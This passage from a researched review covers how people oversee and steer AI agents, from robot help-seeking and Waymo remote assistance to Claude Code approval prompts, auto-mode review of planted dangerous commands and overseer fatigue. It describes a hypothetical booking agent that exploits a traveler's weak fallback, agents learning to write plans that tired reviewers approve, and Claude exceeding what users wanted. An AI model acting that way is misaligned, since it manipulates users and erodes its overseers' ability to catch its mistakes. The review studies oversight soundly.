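Suppose the model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 on nine examples. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For a success rate of 80%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

If the model now gives the plastic bowl 0.52 and the metal bowl 0.34, both options pass and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.11, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot uses it without asking.

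This works because a new task from the same source, when ranked with the nine examples, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The right option misses the threshold only if the new task comes ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate.

A stricter target leads to more questions. At 90%, the position is 9 and the threshold drops to 0.10, so the robot would also ask in the second case, where the metal bowl had 0.11. At 95%, the position would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the robot would have to offer every option every time. It would need at least 19 examples to avoid this.

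Nine examples can also be unrepresentative. The 80% is an average over all possible sets of nine, and about 7% of those sets give a threshold that works for less than 60% of new tasks. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 examples and made the threshold somewhat stricter, so that the target holds with 99% probability for the particular set they collected. Labeling the examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks.

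Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If three steps each had an independent 75% chance of success, the whole task would have only a 42% chance. KnowNo therefore scores each example by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. It applies the resulting threshold at every step, so the target covers the whole task.

#### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, though the model was given only some of them. The other was given ambiguous or potentially unsafe instructions in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a set level. They tuned that level in simulation so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

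| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Average number of options kept | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | – | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
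| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | Never |

KnowNo met its target for choosing the right plan in both tests, and it asked less often than the simpler method. It still asked questions in 67 of every 100 kitchen trials. This raised the number of right plans by about 25, so most of the questions probably didn't change the outcome.

The language models in these tests are long outdated, and most of the results come from Google's PaLM 2. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to prefer options D and E regardless of their content, the method still reached its target success rate for kitchen plans but asked questions in 86% of cases. A better model should need fewer questions for the same success rate.

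#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. The kitchen robot chose the right plan in 87% of its tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee also depends on the text given to the model mentioning all the relevant objects, and on the robot being physically able to carry out the chosen plan. New tasks must also resemble the examples used for calibration, so a threshold calibrated on bowls and blocks may not hold for knives.

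An 85% target is an average over all tasks, so a robot could meet it by being right nearly every time on easy tasks and only half the time on ambiguous ones. The target also treats all failures equally, so putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl counts the same as putting a metal bowl in a microwave, even though only the second could start a fire.

The person also has to answer correctly, and Ren and colleagues assumed that people always would. If people chose the wrong option in a tenth of their answers, the kitchen robot's share of correct plans could fall by up to seven percentage points.

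### Who writes the menu

In KnowNo, a person can choose option E when none of the other options is right, and then tell the robot what to do. But the robot offers E only if it reaches the confidence threshold, like any other option. If the robot offers two wrong options without E, the person can only stop it. A designer could add E to every question without weakening the guarantee, since adding an option can't remove a right answer from the list. That still wouldn't help when the model is confident in a single wrong option, because then the robot doesn't ask.

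Whoever writes the list can gain a lot of power, even if the person choosing is free to refuse. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analyzed this in their 1978 paper *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, only one body can propose a public budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fixed fallback budget applies.

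Romer and Rosenthal were writing about public spending, but their reasoning can also illustrate what might happen with an agent. Suppose a traveler would ideally spend €400 on a hotel and minds every euro above that as much as every euro below it. The agent aims for €900, perhaps because its maker earns a commission. If the traveler refuses, the agent books nothing and the traveler spends €0.

Suppose a traveler ideally wants to spend €400 on a hotel. Booking nothing leaves them €400 away from that ideal, so they will accept any price between €0 and €800. If the agent offers a hotel for €790, the traveler accepts because the price is €390 from their ideal, but they end up hardly better off than with no hotel. If they could type "spend €400" instead, and the agent did so, they would get exactly what they wanted.

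Extra options don't necessarily help. If the agent lists hotels at 7.9, 8.4 and 9, the traveler picks the one at 7.9 and gets the same result as before. A rule requiring at least one option under €500 would help, because the agent would no longer control the range.

The traveler's fallback also makes a big difference. If a friend offers a sofa that the traveler values as much as a €300 hotel, the traveler will refuse anything above 5, and the agent can get no more than 4.9. If having nowhere to sleep would be as bad as −1 on this scale, the traveler will accept anything up to 9, and the agent gets nearly its best possible outcome. An agent therefore has the most power over people who urgently need it to do something.

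The example assumes that the agent knows the traveler's ideal and their fallback, makes a single offer, and loses nothing by annoying them. Real agents usually try again after a refusal, so a traveler who expects a better offer can hold out for it. The traveler can also switch to another service. But every refusal takes time, so someone in a hurry may accept an early offer.

The person can do badly even when the agent means well. An agent that wrongly believes the traveler wants a €900 hotel will offer one. The traveler refuses, because the price is €500 away from their ideal, and gets nothing. Free text would also solve this problem, provided the agent acted on it.

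### One word to a driverless car

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses bounded questions on public roads. On the morning of January 12, 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, but several drivers passed it. The car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

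This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board is still investigating the cause and hasn't explained why the assistant answered "No".

#### How remote assistance works

Waymo describes its remote assistants as advisers. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), they can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras and see a 3D picture of what the car perceives. The car and the assistant communicate mainly through questions and answers. For example, a car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones may ask which lane the cones close. The questions are often multiple-choice, according to a Waymo statement quoted in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*.

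Besides answering questions, assistants can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or, in the most complex situations, draw a path for it to consider. The car evaluates this input and may stop instead if that seems safest. In soft-steering terms, the assistant starts with bounded choices and can move on to suggestions.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants respond when a car sends a request, and that the car can use or reject their advice. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those abroad.

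Some remote staff have stronger powers. Certain Waymo employees in the US can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, although by February 2026 they had done so only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can override a car by driving it themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

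#### Why the car followed bad advice

In Austin, the right answer, "yes", was among the assistant's options, but the wording may have made a mistake easier because it combined two questions. A "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions might have prompted the assistant to look for the stop arms, and they would have shown whether the car's assessment differed from the assistant's on the type of vehicle or on its signals.

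Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies about remote assistance, and all said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told the office that under the industry's definition, the vehicle alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. The Austin case makes this less reassuring. A vehicle requests help when it is uncertain, so the advice matters most when the vehicle has the least evidence for rejecting it.

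The belief update used for suggestions shows how much an answer can change the car's belief. Suppose the car was 80% sure that the bus had active signals, and it assumes that assistants are right 95% of the time. A "no" lowers the probability to 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95), or about 17%. That is still far too high a chance of driving past a bus as children board. A car that acted on the more likely possibility would leave, while one that considered the possible harm would stay stopped or ask someone else. Waymo's public descriptions don't explain how much weight its cars give to an answer, so these numbers are only an illustration.

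Markey's office also asked whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. A missing license seems an unlikely explanation because the assistant was in Michigan, and the assistants without US licenses are Waymo's overseas staff, who make up half of its remote workforce. A delay also seems unlikely because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a slightly delayed picture should have shown them too.

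It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in, and that Markey has urged federal safety officials to investigate. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That seems right for this case, because either a cautious car or a more careful assistant would have prevented the violation, though it leaves open who should be held responsible for the assistant's "No."

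#### The other school buses

Wrong answers from assistants probably don't explain the whole pattern. By December 2025, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo said a software problem had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). It recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

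In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, opened a review of whether that update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That would be encouraging, although a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

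### Choosing at the level of the plan

A person who answers questions about one step at a time may never get the chance to say that the steps themselves are wrong. Some agents therefore write out a plan and let the person change it before or during the work.

He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, studied this with a prototype called AMBIPOM. Its planner, a language model, divides a question among four specialized agents for code, math, web search and common sense. The screen shows the plan as a diagram in which each box is a step and each arrow shows where one step's result goes next. People can change the plan in four ways:

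- type a comment, after which the planner rewrites the whole plan
- select some steps and type a comment, after which the planner rewrites only those steps
- add, delete, reword or reconnect steps by hand
- merge or split steps, either by hand or by having the language model do it

Manual edits override the planner, while typed comments steer it softly.

#### More tools, no better answers

Thirteen people from one industry research lab each used both AMBIPOM and a baseline system that offered only whole-plan comments and basic manual edits. Seven started with AMBIPOM and six with the baseline. On each system, participants watched a demonstration, did a practice task and answered four questions, such as how many chapters the *Harry Potter* books have on average. Each question came with a plan that could contain errors, and participants had to correct any errors and use the plan to find the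 answer.

| Average result | Baseline | AMBIPOM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Essential steps in the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Individual operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |
| Rounds of editing and running | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Mental effort of direct edits | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Direct edits matched intention (out of 7) | 6.4 | 6.2 |

The extra tools didn't produce the better plans that He and colleagues expected. The gap in correct answers was only four of 52 tasks, too small to show that the tools did harm. Direct edits took less mental effort with AMBIPOM, although participants performed about 50% more operations.

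People used the four methods for different purposes. Many made broad changes with a comment, then fixed details by hand. Participants found comments less tiring than manual edits but thought the results matched their intentions less closely. One participant compared a whole-plan comment to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would wreck the plan. Merging and splitting with the model's help was the most popular method for changing the plan's structure, and nobody chose manual editing as their overall favorite.

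Of the 178 comments, 169 told the planner what to do, such as splitting a step in two, and only nine described what was wrong. People apparently didn't trust the planner to find a solution from a description of the problem, or didn't think to ask.

Participants also checked less as they got tired. Early in the session they often inspected intermediate results. Later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible, and being able to edit every step is of little use if users stop reading the steps.

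#### Rewriting all of the plan or part of it

He and colleagues also tested how well the planner, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, followed comments. They took 200 correct plans, damaged them in various ways to create 1,150 test cases, and gave the planner a comment that described the repair. For the math questions, they ran the repaired plans and checked the answers.

| Repair needed | Rewrites the whole plan | Rewrites selected steps, sees only those | Rewrites selected steps, sees the whole plan |
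|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Selecting a few steps works well when the problem lies inside one of them, but badly when the repair has to fit in with the rest of the plan. The planner must keep the same inputs and outputs at the edges of the selection, which limits what a comment can achieve even if it describes the repair perfectly.

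Its advantage is that it leaves the other steps unchanged, but the whole-plan rewrites also left at least 97% of them unchanged on average, for every type of repair. The participant who worried about the plan may have been too pessimistic, but the test comments named the exact steps to change, and real users are often vaguer.

#### Lists, diagrams and better planners

He and colleagues describe two other systems, Cocoa and Magentic-UI, that show the plan as a simple list in which people can add, edit or remove steps. A list is easier to read, but it doesn't show which steps can run in parallel or which steps use each result. Somebody who deletes the hotel search from a list may not notice that the taxi booking needs the hotel's address. AMBIPOM's baseline offered similar basic edits on a diagram, and people did at least as well with it as with the full set of tools. Basic edits and a comment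 box may therefore be enough for plans of this size, but He and colleagues didn't test the three systems against each other.

Better planning models also make fewer errors for people to fix. For the 200 test questions, GPT-3.5 produced 51 faulty plans and 16 unreadable ones, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. As such errors become rarer, a larger share of edits will probably come from people wanting something different, such as a hotel nearer the station. The study provides less evidence about those edits because most of its questions had a single correct answer.

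## When to step in, and whether people notice

The agent decides when to offer people a bounded choice, but people have to decide when to give a suggestion, a correction or a hint. They can only do that if they notice that something is going wrong.

### What an intervention is worth

The value of stepping in at a given moment is the expected change in the final outcome, less the cost of the interruption:

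V = E(outcome with the intervention) − E(outcome without it) − c

The cost c includes the person's time and any work the agent has to pause or repeat.

Suppose a booking agent may be about to make a mistake that would cost a traveler €200. Let p be the probability that it is going wrong, f the probability that a hint would then fix the problem, and s the probability that a hint would spoil a run that was going well. The value is

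V = p × f × 200 − (1 − p) × s × 200 − c

In the InterruptBench tests, the best agent succeeded after about half of the hints, and hints occasionally spoiled good runs, so f = 0.5 and s = 0.03 are reasonable guesses. If the traveler thinks there is a 30% chance of a mistake, a hint is worth €30 − €4.20, or €25.80, before the cost of interrupting. If the chance is only 2%, the hint is worth €2 − €5.88, a loss of €3.88 even before that cost. The traveler does better to leave the agent alone when the chance of a mistake is below the break-even point of just under 6%.

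Timing changes these numbers. As the agent works, the traveler can see more clearly whether it is going wrong, but the mistake also gets harder to undo. Once the agent has paid for a non-refundable fare, f is zero. The best moment to step in is therefore often the last step boundary before an irreversible action, unless the agent would waste a lot of work by then. But to catch that moment, the traveler has to keep watching, even during the many steps where there is nothing to do.

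### A supervisor that learns when to step in

Watching an agent can take less effort if the supervisor looks quickly at every step and thinks carefully only when the quick look suggests that the step matters. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built an AI supervisor that works this way. The study is only indirect evidence about people, but they could measure the value of an intervention in a way that would be very hard with human supervisors.

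The agent under supervision answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and it tends to get stuck on subtasks. In one example, its first search finds the actress it needs to identify, but it then runs three more searches on the same film.

After each step, the software asks the supervisor model whether the agent's next action will strongly influence the final result. It compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", which takes about 0.3 seconds. A higher probability of "yes" makes the second stage more likely, and the operator can adjust a threshold to make it rarer or more frequent. In the second stage, the supervisor reasons for about 30 seconds and writes the agent a short note, such as the exact search to try. The agent sees the note for one action only.

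A typical task took about six turns and one note. That comes to roughly 30 seconds of supervision, compared with about three minutes if the supervisor had reasoned at every turn.

#### Replaying the same moment

To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues returned to saved points in earlier runs and tried four different notes at each one. They ran the agent twice with each note and twice without any, then compared the final scores. The difference is the value of the intervention before subtracting a penalty for intervening. Two runs give a noisy estimate, but a traveler can't replay a booking at all to find out whether a hint helped.

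The second stage learned to write notes that raised the score, but the quick check learned to rank moments by how far notes moved the score in either direction. Suppose the agent would score 0.5 if left alone. At one moment, the four notes lead to scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. At another, all four lead to 0.7. The first moment gets a priority of 0.4 and the second gets only 0.2, even though the notes don't raise the score on average at the first moment and raise it by 0.2 at the second.

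This ranking suits a supervisor that has learned which notes are good. A less skilled supervisor would do better to step in at the second moment, because a bad note also does the most damage at the first.

#### Better than planning or checking afterwards

On its own, the agent averaged 42.7 out of 100 across seven sets of questions. The table shows how much three kinds of supervision by the same model changed that score, before and after training.

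| Supervision | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| A plan before the agent starts | +1.0 | +3.2 |
| A check of the finished answer | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| Notes during the work | +1.8 | +6.7 |

Notes during the work helped most, adding 1.84 points with an untrained supervisor and 6.66 with a trained one. The trained supervisor averaged only 0.93 notes per task.

More frequent notes increased the gain, which reached 17.11 points at the highest frequency, although each note contributed most when notes were rare. But a supervisor that names the next search at every turn is doing much of the task itself. The supervisor here also ran on a newer and stronger model than the agent did, so some of the gain probably comes from the better model doing more of the work.

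Shen and colleagues also tried the supervisor on a team of five agents: a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer. The supervisor could attach a note to whatever one agent passed to the next, or send the work back. Without training, it lowered the team's score by 1.04 points when it intervened at about a quarter of the turns, and by 7.14 points when it had to intervene at every handoff. Intervening at every handoff also increased the work from 9.2 turns per task to 24.1. After training, the supervisor raised the score by 3.90 and 5.34 points in the same two conditions.

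The most useful lesson for human supervisors is that stepping in well is a skill of its own. The same model gained far more once it had practiced, and frequent intervention without practice was worse than none. People who comment on everything an agent does may well get worse results than if they said nothing.

The study can't show how good people are at this. People don't assess every step in a third of a second, and they get tired. But the supervisor in the study saw only the same question and search results as the agent. A traveler knows things the agent can't look up, such as whether they would mind a night bus, and human hints are often valuable for that reason. The search tasks also involved no payments or deletions, so the supervisor never had to step in before an irreversible action.

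### How people step in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded what people do when they can interrupt an agent at any time. Twenty people in their twenties each worked with a browser agent on 20 web tasks, ten that the researchers set and ten of their own. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, highlighted each action before taking it. People could let it continue, pause it, or take over and click for themselves. The dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 recordings.

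An intervention in this dataset means the person carried out one or more steps, so it overrides the agent at those steps. If the person then hands back control, the intervention also steers the agent softly, because the agent continues from the page where the person stopped.

In the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. In people's own tasks, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, which would be about 3.7 per task, so the two sets of figures don't fit together.)

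People stepped in for three main reasons. Some corrected mistakes, such as when the agent chose a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Others helped with parts of a page that the agent couldn't handle, such as drop-down menus and captchas. People also stepped in to state a preference. Participants who asked for toothpaste often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent about to choose the wrong one. Preferences like this are hard to state at the start because people may not know they have them until the agent is about to go against them.

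Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four types by how often and when they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they handed control back.

| Type | How often they step in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | They usually finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | They alternate with the agent |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | The agent finishes alone |
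| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | They hand control back |

The types are plausible, but the researchers set their clustering method to find four groups, and with only 20 people those groups are very small. The same person might also behave differently with a bank transfer than with a search for baby names.

#### Predicting an interruption

If an agent could predict when its user would step in, it could ask at those moments and otherwise keep working. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction at every step and report that accuracy rose by 61 to 63 percentage points.

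That result is weaker than it sounds, because a program that never predicts an intervention would score just as well. Training raised the accuracy of the more accurate model, a version of Google's Gemma, from 24% to 85%, largely because the untrained version predicted an intervention at almost every step. People stepped in at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so always predicting no intervention also gives 85%. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the trained Gemma predicted 16 interventions, got eight right and missed 29.

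Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and time to reason, was less accurate overall but caught 21 of the 37 interventions. It also raised 74 false alarms, compared with Gemma's eight, or about five extra false alarms for each extra intervention caught. Gemini's predictions would be more useful than Gemma's if missing an intervention is more than five times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. That could easily be true before a payment, but probably not during a search.

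Guo and colleagues then built the predictions into a working agent that asked for help only when it predicted the user would step in. Sixteen people, four of whom had taken part in the first study, rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 had rated the older version. The researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random, and people may simply have liked getting fewer questions. The ratings also can't show whether users caught more mistakes.

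A deeper problem with training an agent on when users step in is that, if they regularly overlook a certain kind of mistake, the agent will learn that it doesn't need to ask about those mistakes.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic has much larger-scale usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before many actions by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

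The same experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is everything Claude does between starting work and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor Claude, stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is a reasonable reading, but Anthropic acknowledges others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input. New users start with approval prompts by default, and people who approve each action have less need to interrupt. The data also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day and may have worked differently from the start.

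The interruption rate also remains low despite the rise. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many of those turns probably ended before there was anything to interrupt.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and to change the requirements in 5%. Both are hints in the sense used here. In another 17%, they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% because they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves.

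Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent therefore makes some of the decisions about when a person steps in, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking at the wrong moments.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Usage data can't show how often people miss an agent's bad actions, because nobody knows how many bad actions they approved. To find out, a researcher has to deliberately insert a bad action and see whether people catch it. Anthropic did this before it changed Claude Code's default setting, and published the result in August 2026.

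#### The experiment

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

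Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic tested the same commands in auto mode, where another AI model checks Claude's actions, and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the danger, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

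Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, a lower rate than their average, so they weren't making up for its weaknesses.

#### Tired, or not looking

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

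The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts after seeing too many. But five out of six testers approved the command even early in the session, so fatigue can't be the main reason people approved it. The decline itself is also a little uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the planted command, and people who click quickly might both reach 50 prompts sooner and read less.

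People can do much better when they expect danger. The developer Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyzes more than 40,000 plays. Players caught about two thirds of the threats on average and missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer.

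About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew they were supposed to find them. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, and nobody had told them to look for it. The players had also chosen to play a security game, so they may have known more about security. Still, the contrast suggests that many people can recognize a dangerous command but don't read ordinary prompts closely enough to notice one. Some players who caught every threat also blocked many safe commands. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

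#### Whose study it was

Anthropic had a reason to want to find that people review commands poorly, because it was about to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. In the same article, it promotes the change by saying that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more code contributions.

The design may also have made people look worse than they are. A tester in somebody else's test environment has little to lose, and approving a destructive command there might be sensible. Developers might read more carefully if the command could delete their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

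Auto mode's 89% is hard to judge without knowing how often it also blocked harmless commands, since a program that blocked every command would score 100%. The August article doesn't report that rate for this test. Anthropic's March engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff, which is low enough to remove most of the worry that auto mode scored well by blocking too much.

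The March post also reports a harder test, using 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than its user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it identified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user asked to approve the overwrite would know whether they had meant that, which is an advantage of human review over automated review. Willison points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test.

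Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Neither the company's interest nor the artificial setting seems enough to explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. The exact 13.6% figure is less reliable, and applying it to an engineer reviewing a change to a live banking system would be a mistake.

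#### What a prompt costs

By the value formula, approval prompts can be a poor use of attention. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes five seconds, and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They would spend about ten hours answering prompts for each dangerous command they stopped. If they caught 89%, it would take about an hour and a half. The danger rate and the time per prompt are invented, but the time per catch would stay long for any danger this rare.

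Automatic review leaves people with fewer prompts to answer. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, says its automated reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if people read rare prompts more carefully than routine ones, but the 17% detection rate early in the sessions gives little reason to assume they will.

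#### Plans get more scrutiny

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

The rejection rates alone don't prove it. If 3% of commands were unacceptable, a perfect reviewer would reject 3%. People can also reject a plan because they want something different, while a command to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with. But a plan covers things on which the user is the authority, and it comes once, before the work, when changes are easy to make. A person with limited attention probably has more influence by focusing on the plan.

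### What people need to know to steer well

People already decide more about the plan than about its execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

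Permission prompts are therefore about the part of the work people have mostly handed over, which may be another reason people approve them so readily.

The study also rated each person's expertise in the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and notice when it gets the month-end wrong. The model then classified whether the session had succeeded. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests.

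| Outcome | Novice | More expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so people don't seem to need deep mastery. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

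In terms of the value formula, people who know the subject notice sooner that an agent is going wrong, and their hints are more likely to fix the problem. The results for sessions in trouble fit this best, because someone in those sessions has to recognize the mistake and say what to do instead. Experts also got more out of each prompt, which led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice.

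The strongest reply is that the study's measures of expertise and success may partly overlap, since the model judged both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes smoothly can make anyone look knowledgeable. Success is also easier to verify when users say clearly that they got what they wanted, which Anthropic suggests may have helped managers score well.

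The researchers compared sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, so the experts' higher success wasn't just a result of choosing easier kinds of task. But they couldn't see whether anyone later used the code, and they didn't assign expertise at random. The link between knowledge and success is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the skill

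If good steering depends on knowing the subject, people need to keep that knowledge even when an agent does most of the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people lose this knowledge, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening at any moment. They then have to step in mainly in rare and difficult situations, for which they are now badly prepared. For instance, a programmer who only approves an agent's code may no longer understand the program well enough to repair it when the agent fails.

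Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to evaluate agents and sometimes to train them, but a tired reviewer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If training counts those approvals as successes, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to accept, which makes the next review even less careful. They don't show that this has happened.

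They answer three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. That is more to keep track of, and agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but say that people need attention and judgment to use an explanation, and these are what wear down. A wrong explanation can also make people trust a wrong action, and no interface can fix a workday with too many approvals in it.
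- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training on human preferences doesn't help if people prefer outputs that discourage them from checking.

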